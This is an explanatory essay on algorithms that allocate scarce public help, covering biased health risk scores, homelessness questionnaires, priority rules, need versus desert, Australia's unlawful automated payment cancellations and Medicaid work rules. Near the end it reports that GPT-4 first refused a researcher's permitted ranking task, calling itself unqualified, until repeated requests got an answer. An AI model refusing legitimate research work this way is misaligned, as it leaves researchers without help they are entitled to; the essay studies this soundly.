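Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on the company's data, though both sides hoped to put an improved version into use. The researchers also offered free help to other developers, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

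Checks on other health algorithms have not become routine. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, a later study, reports that there is still no agreed quantitative method for assessing whether models in use will produce biased results. An ordinary check might also have missed this problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity, because hospitals measure it well and it tracks the use of care. Finding the problem required comparing how ill patients from different groups were when they had the same score.

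### Ranking homeless people

Many homelessness services have ranked people for housing with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire with direct questions about need. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in Los Angeles, which had more than 75,000 homeless people in 2024 and 22,266 units of permanent housing, most of them occupied. People answer 35 questions about their housing history, risks, daily life and health, and their points add up to a score from 0 to 17. Those who scored 8 or more used to join a queue, ordered from highest score to lowest, for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with services.

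The tool's reliability is open to doubt because it depends on what people report about themselves. Someone might admit to drug use or an assault to an outreach worker they know but deny it to a stranger at a shelter, and the two interviewers would record different scores even if neither made a mistake. Claimants who know that a high score leads to a home also have a reason to exaggerate. Los Angeles withholds some information about the process, partly to stop people from gaming it.

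Johnston and colleagues cite findings by the Los Angeles homelessness authority that the tool did not accurately capture vulnerability and that White people tended to score higher than others. A committee in Los Angeles found that Black people returned to homelessness at much higher rates, which makes their lower scores hard to explain as a real difference in need. Black people still received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups, so lower scores do not seem to have kept them out of it overall.

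The questionnaire's creators have repeatedly said that they did not design it to match people to housing. Los Angeles has adopted a revised questionnaire meant to assess vulnerability more accurately, and now uses the score to decide who is eligible rather than to rank them. A person with 13 points therefore no longer automatically comes ahead of a person with 12, but small errors can still affect whether someone close to the cut-off is eligible.

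### What "families first" means when there are four homes

Even with a perfectly valid score, officials would still have to decide how to share out too few homes. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two kinds of priority rule. Under strict priority, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next, while under weighted priority each category gets a fixed share of the help.

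Suppose a city has 100 homeless people, of whom 20 are in families and 80 are single adults. For simplicity, each home takes one person. Twenty of the 100 are refugees, and ten of them are in families, compared with ten of the 80 people who aren't refugees. The city houses families first, and draws lots when there aren't enough homes for everyone in a category.

| Homes available | Refugees housed | Others housed | Gap in percentage points | Refugees' chance relative to others' |
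|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5 | 4 times |
| 20 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5 | 4 times |
| 60 | 75% | 56% | 19 | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | Equal |

With four homes, the "families first" rule leaves single adults no chance of being housed, which its name does not suggest. The rule also favours refugees, although it never mentions them. They are four times as likely to be housed as other claimants, but the gap is 7.5 percentage points, much less than when there are 20 homes. An official looking at the gap might think the rule was doing little harm, while a claimant who was not a refugee could point to the ratio. Moon and Guha's paradox is broader than this contrast, because they argue that when resources are very scarce, even well-meant priority rules inevitably create worse-off groups and can make people feel inequality more strongly.

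The ratio can become very large when a group has almost no one in the top category. If 19 of the 20 family members were refugees and there were four homes, refugees would have a 19% chance of getting one, 76 times as high as the 0.25% chance for everyone else.

Weighted priority reduces the contrast. If the city reserved 70% of the four homes for families, refugees would have about a 7.8% chance and others about 3.1%, a ratio of 2.5. A single adult's chance would rise from zero to 1.5%, while a family member's would fall from 20% to 14%. If families really are in greater need, weighting makes the result more even by lowering the chances of the people who need homes more.

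In Moon and Guha's own example, based on Toronto shelter data, the effect is much smaller. With enough homes for 5% of the shelter population, strict priority for families would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others. Refugees would be 26% more likely than others to get a home, or 13% more likely under weighted priority. Moon and Guha argue that homeless people may experience the rule through such ratios, but they did not ask any homeless people. People in a shelter might find it hard to notice a difference of 11 people in 1,000, though the complete exclusion of single adults would be easier to see.

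### The worst-off person may not gain the most

Both kinds of rule leave open who should be in the top category. It could be the people who are worst off or the people for whom help would make the most difference. Suppose there is one place in supportive housing and two claimants, Ruth and Daniel.

| | Chance of being homeless in a year without the place | With the place | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
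| Ruth | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Daniel | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

Ruth is worse off, so she gets the place if the worst-off come first, but Daniel gets it if the aim is the greatest gain. This difference doesn't come from a factual error in either rule. The order also depends on the service. If a programme with daily nursing would cut Ruth's chance of homelessness by 60 percentage points, from 90% to 30%, she might come first under both rules.

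Many systems assume that ranking people by need gives the same order as ranking them by how much they would benefit from help. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which lets developers predict need and avoid the harder problem of estimating benefit. Benefit is harder to estimate because each person either receives the help or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Researchers have to infer the missing outcome from similar people who were treated differently.

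In 2023, Tang and colleagues developed an AI system that uses past records to assign homeless people in Los Angeles to queues for basic services, short-term rental help or supportive housing. It tries to maximise the number who leave homelessness. Johnston and colleagues showed the results to 13 local policymakers, who were generally open to such a tool if people used it alongside their own judgment. The designers could require that racial groups receive supportive housing at equal rates or that they leave homelessness at equal rates, but other research suggests that one policy is very unlikely to achieve both.

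*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the two orders in a simulation of health care. Using the same predictions, one policy served patients above a risk threshold, and another served those with the greatest expected benefit for the resources used. The benefit policy did better, and its relative advantage grew as capacity became scarcer. This is partly because the simulation judged the policies by total benefit. Someone who thinks Ruth has the stronger claim because her life is worse would reject that measure.

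### Better predictions or more places?

An agency that wants to reach more people in need can improve its score or pay for more places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these choices using a quantity that Perdomo had introduced earlier, the *prediction-access ratio*:

prediction-access ratio = extra people found by expanding capacity ÷ extra people found by improving prediction

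Capacity is the share of the population that the agency can assess or support. Prediction is measured by R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the model explains. If one more percentage point of capacity finds 12 more people in need, and one more point of R² finds 4, the ratio of the two gains is 3. The agency should then expand capacity unless a point of capacity costs more than three times as much as a point of R².

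Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long people would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year, which counts as long-term unemployment.

| Jobseekers the agency can screen | Long-term unemployed found with the model | Found at random |
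|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 15 |
| 250 | 84 | 38 |
| 400 | About 113 | 60 |

With 100 places, selecting people with the model instead of a lottery would reach 27 more of the people the program is meant to help. Adding 150 places would reach 42 more. A perfect model would reach 100 of them with the original 100 places, but no such model is available to agencies.

More generally, the study's mathematical model shows that once a predictive model explains a moderate share of the variation, a small increase in capacity usually finds more people than an equal increase in R², as long as there are no more places than people in need. Prediction matters most when the agency starts with almost no information, or when its predictive model is nearly perfect and it has just enough places. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), in which Perdomo introduced the ratio, gives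 the intuition that if help does most people some good, it is better to help two people than to search carefully for the one who would gain most.

This supports keeping scores simple. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree with four levels, which fits on a sheet of paper. It identified 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the complex model did. An agency could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people, and its staff could explain the tree to claimants.

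However, these results assume that wrongly selecting someone does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but not for a fraud investigation. They also give equal weight to every person found. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this second assumption matters.

Researchers simulated a cash programme with data from 4,694 Ethiopian households. When the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a small increase in the number of payments helped far more than a similar increase in the number of surveys used to estimate households' poverty. But each payment is $100, while a survey costs about $13. For a typical programme, which has surveyed 20% of households and pays 5%, the higher cost of payments offset their greater benefit, so the researchers found no reason to move money from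 one to the other.

The result changed when they gave more weight to the poorest households. They used a standard formula from development economics, in which the value of a payment b to a household living on w is:

½ × (1/w² − 1/(w + b)²)

By this formula, a $100 payment is worth about 21 times as much to a household living on $300 a year as to one living on $900. Under the simpler aim, each counts as one poor household. Telling them apart mattered much more with the new formula, and the planner did best by spending much of the initial budget on surveys.

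The same study found that, for jobseekers in Germany, most of the benefit of collecting information came from records of their past dealings with the employment agency. Adding other kinds of records helped comparatively little. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also cite research from Wisconsin in which schools could get much of the value of an early-warning system without predicting each student's risk. Some programmes need more detail, however. In a study of eviction prevention they cite, choosing individual households worked substantially better than choosing neighbourhoods.

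## Should an allocator weigh desert as well as need?

*Need* is a claim to help based on how badly off a person is or would be without it. *Desert* is a claim to help, or the loss of one, based on a person's conduct, effort or responsibility. Many benefit systems use both. They cut payments to people who turn down work or miss appointments, on the theory that a claim to public help depends partly on conduct. A need score measures how badly off people are but not how they came to be that way.

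Someone who objects to a benefit cut may think that people's conduct should never affect the help they receive, that parliament rather than software designers should decide how conduct counts, or that a computer cannot tell who is at fault. These objections are independent. A legislature could be right to require work even if it should not let software enforce the requirement, and a perfect record of everyone's behaviour would not show that behaviour should affect benefits.

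### Theories of need

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described the Priority View, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. "Worse off" here refers to a person's absolute level, not how they compare with others. Parfit gave the analogy of people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe even if nobody were lower down. The view gives extra weight to the worst-off without always putting them first, so a large benefit to someone better off can outweigh a small one to someone worse off.

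Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether people have enough, a view philosophers call sufficiency. Suppose ten people each need five units of medicine to survive and there are 40 units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. On this view, helping the worst-off person may achieve little if that person will still have far less than enough.

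John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) defines a claim as a reason to give something to a person because it is owed to them, and not just because giving it would have good results. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A single flat cannot be divided this way, but a lottery can give each claimant a chance of getting it, with better chances for those with stronger claims. Broome accepts that good results sometimes outweigh fairness. He also leaves open what gives people claims, so his account could accommodate desert.

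### Theories of desert and responsibility

Joel Feinberg's *Justice and Personal Desert* (1963) explains that people deserve something because of a fact about themselves. A teacher might have a reason to give a student a high mark if a low one would devastate the student's mother, but her distress can't make the student deserve it. Desert also differs from entitlement. A claimant who satisfies every rule is entitled to a benefit whether or not they deserve it, and a rule can take a benefit away from someone who has done nothing wrong.

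Luck egalitarians think society should compensate people for disadvantages they did not choose, but less, or not at all, for those that result from their own choices. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981) distinguishes the outcome of a deliberate gamble from bad luck a person could not have avoided. G. A. Cohen's *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) makes the difference between choice and luck central to equality. Luck egalitarianism is not quite a theory of desert, because someone who gambles and loses need not be a bad person. In a benefits office, though, either theory would lead an official to ask how the claimant got into difficulty.

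The political scientist Lawrence Mead cared more about what claimants do after they start receiving help. In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) he argued that American welfare programmes were too permissive, and that requiring recipients to work would treat them as equal citizens with the same obligations as everyone else. Stuart White's *The Civic Minimum* (2003) argues that people who share in what others produce should contribute in return if they can, and that caring for others can count as a contribution. But White thinks a government can fairly enforce this only if the economy gives people decent opportunities and protects them from poverty. The principle also applies to rich people who live off inherited wealth, although benefit offices don't deal with them.

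Members of the public tend to mix these ideas. Wim van Oorschot's *Who should get what, and why?* (2000) used a Dutch survey to study five criteria by which people judge who deserves help:

- **Control:** whether claimants are responsible for their own neediness
- **Attitude:** whether they seem grateful and cooperative
- **Reciprocity:** whether they have contributed, or will
- **Identity:** whether they belong to the same group as the person judging
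- **Need:** how badly off they are

Control mattered most, but these findings describe what people believe and don't show that the beliefs are justified. The Dutch tax authority put the identity criterion into practice when its model gave foreigners higher risk scores. An allocator that copied public opinion, or the decisions of officials who shared it, could do the same.

### Objections to asking who is at fault

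Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that luck egalitarianism would mistreat both people judged responsible for their misfortune and people judged blameless. An uninsured driver who carelessly caused a crash would have no claim of justice to medical treatment, however serious the injuries. People judged blameless would get help because the state had classed them as inferior or pitiable. To tell the two groups apart, the state would have to make intrusive judgments about how responsibly people had lived. Anderson thinks equality should instead guarantee everyone, including those who have acted foolishly, what they need to live as equal citizens.

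Jonathan Wolff's *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998) finds a problem even when the state judges correctly. When jobs are plentiful, an unemployed person who wants unconditional sympathy must show that they tried to find work and that no employer wanted them. This means revealing, and perhaps admitting to themselves for the first time, that they lack the talents other people have. Wolff thinks fairness and respect are separate values, and that trying to be perfectly fair can make people feel distrusted and ashamed. He does not conclude that responsibility is irrelevant to fairness.

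Mead could reply that expecting nothing from people is also disrespectful. This is a reasonable argument for expecting something of them, but a weaker one for severe penalties. An agency can expect someone to attend an appointment, and call when they don't, without taking away their rent money. Luck egalitarians could avoid Anderson's worst cases by guaranteeing everyone a basic minimum and considering responsibility only above it.

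### Three claimants and one place

Suppose an agency has one place in supported housing and three claimants. It rates each claimant's wellbeing from 0 to 100, with and without the place, and scores their conduct on whether they have paid their debts and kept appointments.

| | Wellbeing without the place | With the place | Gain | Conduct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir, evicted over unpaid rent | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
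| Beth, left a violent partner | 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 |
| Carl, lost his job when his employer closed | 40 | 60 | 20 | 65 |

Assume that 60 is enough for a decent life. The theories rank the claimants differently.

| View | Order |
|---|---|
| Worst-off always first | Amir, Beth, Carl |
| Parfit's Priority View | Amir, Beth, Carl if each point of benefit counts more than 1.5 times as much for Amir as for Beth; Beth, Amir, Carl if it counts less |
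| Sufficiency | Beth and Carl tied, then Amir |
| Broome's fairness, with claims based on shortfall from 60 | A lottery with chances of 50% for Amir, 30% for Beth and 20% for Carl |
| Desert based on recorded conduct | Carl, Beth, Amir |
| Luck egalitarianism | Amir, Beth, Carl if illness caused Amir's debts; Beth, Carl, Amir if he freely chose to risk eviction |
| Reciprocity | Carl, Beth, Amir, provided the conduct score reflects what each was able to contribute |

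Amir and Carl would gain equally, but the Priority View gives Amir's gain more weight because his life is worse. The luck egalitarian answer depends on a fact missing from the table, and applying White's version of reciprocity would also require finding out what Amir could have done.

An agency that wants to consider everything might use a weighted sum. Let the need score be 100 minus wellbeing without the place, so Amir scores 90, Beth 70 and Carl 60. The agency gives conduct a weight of *w* and divides the rest equally between need and gain:

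score = (1 − w) × (need + gain) ÷ 2 + w × conduct

| Weight on conduct | Amir | Beth | Carl | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 50 | 40 | Amir |
| 20% | 50 | 50 | 45 | Amir and Beth tied |
| 30% | 47.5 | 50 | 47.5 | Beth |
| 40% | 45 | 50 | 50 | Beth and Carl tied |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 55 | Carl |

Amir gets the home at any weight below 20%, Beth between 20% and 40%, and Carl above 40%. The facts about the claimants are the same in every row. A programmer who chose 30% because it seemed moderate would have given the home to Beth.

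Even the percentages can mislead, because their effect depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose the programmer stretches the conduct scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. With conduct weighted at 25%, Carl now gets the home, although Beth would have got it on the original scale. A legislature that voted for "25% for conduct" would not have decided who got the home unless it had also approved the scale. Language models can make this harder to notice, because they can rank claimants without anyone choosing explicit weights.

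This use of weights differs from the weighted priority that Moon and Guha analyse, which divides places between groups. It also differs from a condition. If the agency refused anyone with a conduct score below 40, Amir would get nothing however desperate he became. Most benefit sanctions work like this, with need not counting for anyone below the threshold.

### How desert enters a need or risk score

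An agency can set the weight on conduct to zero and still penalise Amir for his past. Suppose it trains a model to predict how much each person would gain from supported housing. In the records, people with evictions and missed appointments often left the programme early. The model therefore estimates Amir's gain at 5 instead of 20. His total falls from 55 to 47.5, the same as with a 30% weight on conduct, so Beth gets the place.

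The prediction may be accurate, and the agency can use it without thinking Amir deserves less. Either way, he loses the home because of his record. The agency can ask whether it would still count missed appointments if they stopped improving the prediction. If it would, it is using them to judge desert. It should also check whether people like Amir gained little because of something about them or because the programme removed them for missing appointments.

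The same fact can help a claimant under a different score. A questionnaire that treats past evictions as a sign of vulnerability would move Amir up the queue. The inputs to Rotterdam's risk model included caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance, and those to Allegheny County's included a family's contact with the jail. A moralising official might have used the same information. Past debts can also matter after scoring. The Dutch authority inferred from the size of a family's debt that the family had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, then refused to let them repay in instalments.

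Past sanctions have a similar effect when an agency punishes a person's next mistake more severely because of the last one. If an earlier sanction was wrong, it still makes the later ones harsher.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia introduced its Targeted Compliance Framework in 2018, while Robodebt was still running. The framework penalises unemployed people who repeatedly fail to do what their benefit requires, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how it works:

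1. An employment service provider, usually an outside organisation under government contract, sets tasks for the job seeker. If the person misses one without a valid reason, they get a demerit.
2. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, assesses whether the person was capable of doing the tasks. If not, it clears the demerits.
3. If the person was capable, they enter the "Penalty Zone". The next failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'.
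4. After a third failure, the person's payment stops. They must wait four weeks and apply again.

Four weeks without the basic payment costs a single person well over A$1,000, and the payment is already below the poverty line.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if they found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate even if the person was at fault. In explaining the change, the government gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

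Under the old law, fault alone decided whether a person lost the payment. The new law let an official find a person at fault and still conclude that they should keep the money, perhaps because they needed it badly. But the software stayed the same. When an official recorded a failure without an excuse, the computer cancelled the payment automatically, and the official never considered whether the person should keep it anyway.

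The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, thought the amendment would only make the law match existing practice. Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. External lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*.

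By then the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that First Nations people made up 46% of this group but only about 16% of those using the employment service. These shares imply that First Nations job seekers were more than four times as likely as others to be affected, though they do not show why.

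The department then decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had considered the matter properly. Its staff therefore had to guess, sometimes more than three years later, what moral judgment an official would have made. By 1 December 2025 they had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, or about two-thirds, which suggests that proper consideration would often have changed the result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still thought the approach unfair, because people had to find old evidence to correct the government's mistake.

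Robodebt used a calculation that the law had never allowed, whereas the compliance software kept applying a legal rule after parliament had replaced it. The software would have passed a test of whether it still did what its designers intended, so someone had to compare it with the new statute to find the error.

### Can administrative data show fault?

A computer record can show that someone missed an appointment. To blame the person, an official also needs to know that they had been told about it, could have attended, and had no good reason to be elsewhere. Critics of automated sanctions argue that administrative data rarely contains these facts.

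The Australian figures largely support them. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone. It rejected 27% of the allegations, or about 4,900, after talking to the person. In a slightly shorter period, the most common reasons for rejection were medical conditions (21%) and confusion about the requirement, such as going to the right place on the wrong day (also 21%). Another 10% of rejections involved a major personal crisis. In 7% there had been no failure, for example because the person had attended on time.

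A separate check suggests that many of the tasks were unrealistic. In three months of 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people who had collected enough demerits to face the Penalty Zone. It found that 51% were unable to meet the requirements in their job plans. In about 60% of those cases, the finding rested mainly on information the person had just disclosed. Anyone who judged these people from their files alone would have mistaken inability for unwillingness.

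*An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes the case of Mr R, whose unemployment payment Centrelink approved on 21 July 2025 and cancelled two days later. Centrelink said he had not agreed to a job plan within 28 days of an interview. If the agency counted correctly, nearly all of those 28 days must have passed before it approved his claim. In a database, a missing agreement looks the same whether the claimant refused to sign or the agency mishandled the process. O'Donovan says the case involved a series of administrative failures.

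Services Australia accepted 73% of the alleged failures in the Penalty Zone, so by the agency's own standard the records were right more often than wrong. People in the Penalty Zone are a small and unusual group, so the error rate among other job seekers could be higher or lower.

A fair reply to the critics is that human officials also judge fault, often badly. Service providers' employees had recorded most of the alleged failures. In a desk review of demerits and similar events, the department removed almost one in five. The Services Australia officers who corrected the providers also had little information on file and sometimes knew little about the person's history. In the interviews examined by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the result depended most on how well job seekers could argue for themselves and whether they were willing to tell a stranger about their personal circumstances.

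This is the problem Wolff described. A man who missed an appointment because he was drunk or could not read the letter may keep his income if he says so, but may lose it if he is too ashamed to. Talking to claimants brings out facts that the database lacks, but it favors people who are forthcoming and confident, and neither trait is good evidence of innocence.

So the evidence shows that someone has to ask the claimant, and that even this will miss some good excuses. It does not show that people judge fault better than software when both have only the file. Software could book the conversation, explain the rule in plain language and collect the records that support an excuse. The Australian system instead suspended the payments of people in the Penalty Zone as soon as a provider recorded a new failure, before an officer had heard their explanation. At least some of the people behind those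 4,900 rejected failures therefore went without money while they proved that they had a good reason.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also questions how much job seekers can achieve through their own conduct. Unemployment in Australia is close to the lowest level that economists think the country can sustain without rising inflation, so many people will not find lasting work however hard they try. Mead could still require effort, but this limit on employment weakens any rule that treats long-term unemployment as evidence of not trying. It also bears directly on White's condition that people must have a decent opportunity to contribute.

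### The penalties return

Australia is keeping the framework. In late 2025 the government announced A$44 million to fix it, largely for staff who will consider people's circumstances before reducing or cancelling payments (The Point, 2026). On 26 October 2026, DEWR resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to, and suspending the payments of those who refuse suitable work. People Matters (2026) reports that penalties for persistent failures, the kind that affected the 964, should return in the first quarter of 2027. The department's head has promised that each type of penalty will resume only once its software and decisions comply with the law.

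Welfare groups say the department has not shown that it has solved the problems. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, says the agency cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under rules that are now back in force. Parliament also ordered the department in 2022 to adopt safeguards for job seekers who use its digital services, but these were still in draft after a public consultation in September 2026.

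### Medicaid work requirements

The United States is about to apply a much larger conduct test. A 2025 law requires many adults on Medicaid to spend at least 80 hours a month working, studying or doing community service. States will have to check the status of about 20 million people, according to *Feds unveil new Medicaid work requirement rules* (Vollers, 2026). The rule mainly covers adults who qualified when states expanded Medicaid to people with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level, or $22,025 for a single person in 2026 (Families USA, 2026).

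Supporters defend the work requirement partly as reciprocity and partly as a way to protect others in greater need. Niasse (2026), in *US agency announces interim guidance on Medicaid work requirements*, quotes a remark that the people affected were "crowding out" programmes meant for others. If that is the aim, the requirement should remove people who could work but refuse to, and keep those who work or cannot.

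Arkansas's experience suggests that weighing desert as well as need is difficult. In June 2018, two years after the state began using an algorithm to set home-care hours, it started requiring Medicaid recipients aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours of work or other approved activity a month, at first only online. The state used its own data to exempt many people automatically. People who failed to comply for three months lost their coverage for the rest of the year, and about 18,000 had lost it by December.

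Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements — Results from the First Year in Arkansas*, surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and in states without a work requirement. In the affected age group, the share without health insurance rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018. Employment did not rise compared with the other groups. More than 95% of the people the policy targeted already seemed to meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption, but about a third had not heard of it. Many of those who lost coverage therefore probably lost it for not reporting rather than for not working.

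A federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. In a follow-up, *Medicaid Work Requirements in Arkansas* (2020), Sommers, Chen and colleagues found that most of the coverage losses had been reversed and that employment had still not increased. Among people who had lost Medicaid, 56% said they had delayed care because of the cost. The surveys were too small to rule out a modest effect on employment, and the policy ran for less than a year, so some of its effects might not have appeared. But it was a very poor way to find people who refused to work, because it mostly tested whether people knew about a website and could use it.

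The new federal rule is meant to avoid this. According to GIV Healthcare, states must check records such as payroll data before asking people for documents, and must give those they cannot verify 30 days to send proof. They must repeat the check at least every six months. Dan Brillman, an official at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, said that if data shows someone is working or exempt, "that person should not have to track down paperwork to prove it" (quoted in Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026)).

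This is a sensible use of administrative data, which is much better at showing that someone qualifies than that they don't. A payslip for 100 hours is good evidence that someone worked, but a missing payslip could mean that they were idle or that they cleaned houses for cash. The exemption for "medically frail" people has a similar weakness. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that states must maintain lists of diagnosis codes to help identify these people. Someone who is too ill to work but has not seen a doctor will have no code. Like the hospital algorithm that used past spending as a measure of illness, such a list can make people who get little care look healthy.

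The 80-hour line is also the kind of condition that excluded Amir. Someone who works 79 hours has contributed almost as much as someone who works 80, and may be much sicker, but only the second meets the requirement. A state's software can apply this line consistently, but that does not make it a good measure of reciprocity.

States must have the requirement in place by 1 January 2027, and CMS (2026) said in June that Nebraska had already started. The agency published its detailed rule only seven months before the deadline. Pradhan and Liss (2026) report in *Trump's Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* that the rule disrupted months of work on the computer systems that determine eligibility.

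On 13 November, CMS offered states a "hold harmless" period until 30 June 2027. States that choose it must still check whether people meet the Medicaid work requirement, but they will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. KFF expects this to protect many people who would otherwise lose coverage because they could not navigate the process (*CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2026). States have until 11 December to tell CMS what they will do. As of 20 November, four states, including California and Connecticut, planned to delay enforcement (Casolo, *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026).

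A state that uses the delay could contact a random sample of the people its software failed to clear and find out how many were working, caring for someone or ill. If most of them were, as in Arkansas, the state would know before July that its system was bad at identifying people who refuse to work. Legislators who believe in reciprocity would have as much reason to fix the system as legislators who think health care should depend on need alone.

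## How do language models decide who should get help?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of writing to predict what text comes next. An agency can give it two claimants' files and ask who should get a home. The model will usually name one of them and give a reason that sounds sensible. The agency doesn't have to choose an outcome to predict or decide how many points each of a claimant's answers is worth.

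Outsiders could eventually obtain and examine Robodebt's formula, the points on the VI-SPDAT questionnaire and Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. A language model has no written priority rule. Its choices come from billions of numbers that nobody set with housing in mind, and those choices can change when an official rewords the question or the developer releases a new version. Even someone with a complete copy of the model has to infer its rule by giving it cases and seeing whom it picks.

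### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues tested language models on assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used only Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which they could run on their own computers. Both models are small, and much better ones now exist.

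Language models are unreliable at sorting a long list all at once. The researchers instead showed them two households at a time, with their questionnaire answers, and asked which should get transitional housing, a long-term place with support. The other would get emergency shelter. Comparing every pair of households would have taken 243,253 questions, so the researchers compared roughly 40% of the pairs. A program then treated each comparison as an arrow from the loser to the winner and ranked households by how much time someone following the arrows at random would spend at each one.

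The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model, so each comparison with the VI-SPDAT in this table has two figures. A figure of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

| Rankings compared | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first and second runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first and second runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
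| Llama and VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

St. Louis uses a second score, which measures medical frailty. The models' rankings were also almost unrelated to this score, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.16.

Differing from the VI-SPDAT is not necessarily a fault, since its creators never meant it to match people to housing. The models' inconsistency between runs is harder to justify. A family could be near the top of the queue in one run and near the bottom in the next, with no change in its circumstances.

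The researchers also estimated which answers affected the rankings most. The top five overlapped little from one run to the next, and some answers that appeared in both had opposite effects. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings, including ones about self-harm and abusive relationships. Someone who did not want to discuss these subjects with a stranger might have moved up or down the queue as a result.

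A separate test used ten pairs of households whose details were already public, so the researchers could include larger models. An earlier study had given the same pairs to 458 online workers. Eight models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged each pair ten times. GPT-4 at first refused on the grounds that it was not qualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it answered.

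When given only the household details, the models usually chose the same household each time a pair was repeated. But they applied different principles to different pairs, choosing the more vulnerable household in one and the household with better prospects in another. They were much more consistent when given only predictions of who would become homeless again. GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk household in 94% of its decisions, while the other seven models leaned towards the lower-risk one. American homelessness services are supposed to put the most vulnerable first, so those seven models leaned against the policy.

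The online workers had been similarly divided. This is not very reassuring, because a city that wanted its housing policy to reflect the opinions of untrained members of the public could ask them directly.

### Does agreement with caseworkers show good judgment?

Caseworkers do not always follow official scores, so the models might have matched the workers' judgment better. To check, Pokharel and colleagues looked at who received an intensive housing service. In pairs of single adults where only one received a service, the VI-SPDAT ranked the recipient higher about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51% or 52% for DeepSeek. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only 68 single adults received a service, so the gap between Llama and the VI-SPDAT could be due to chance. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing.

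Even a much higher figure would not have shown that a model judged need well, because whether someone got a place also depended on whether a suitable home was available at the time. A model that matched the caseworkers might also have shared their prejudices, which researchers could detect only with outside evidence, such as the hospital records Grimon and Mills used in Colorado.

### Preferences that go in a circle

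Comparing people two at a time can produce a contradiction called *intransitivity*. Suppose a language model compares Amir, Beth and Carl, who have all applied for one place in supported housing. It chooses Amir over Beth because he is worse off, Beth over Carl because she would gain more, and Carl over Amir because he has kept his appointments. Each reason sounds reasonable, but together the choices don't determine who should get the place.

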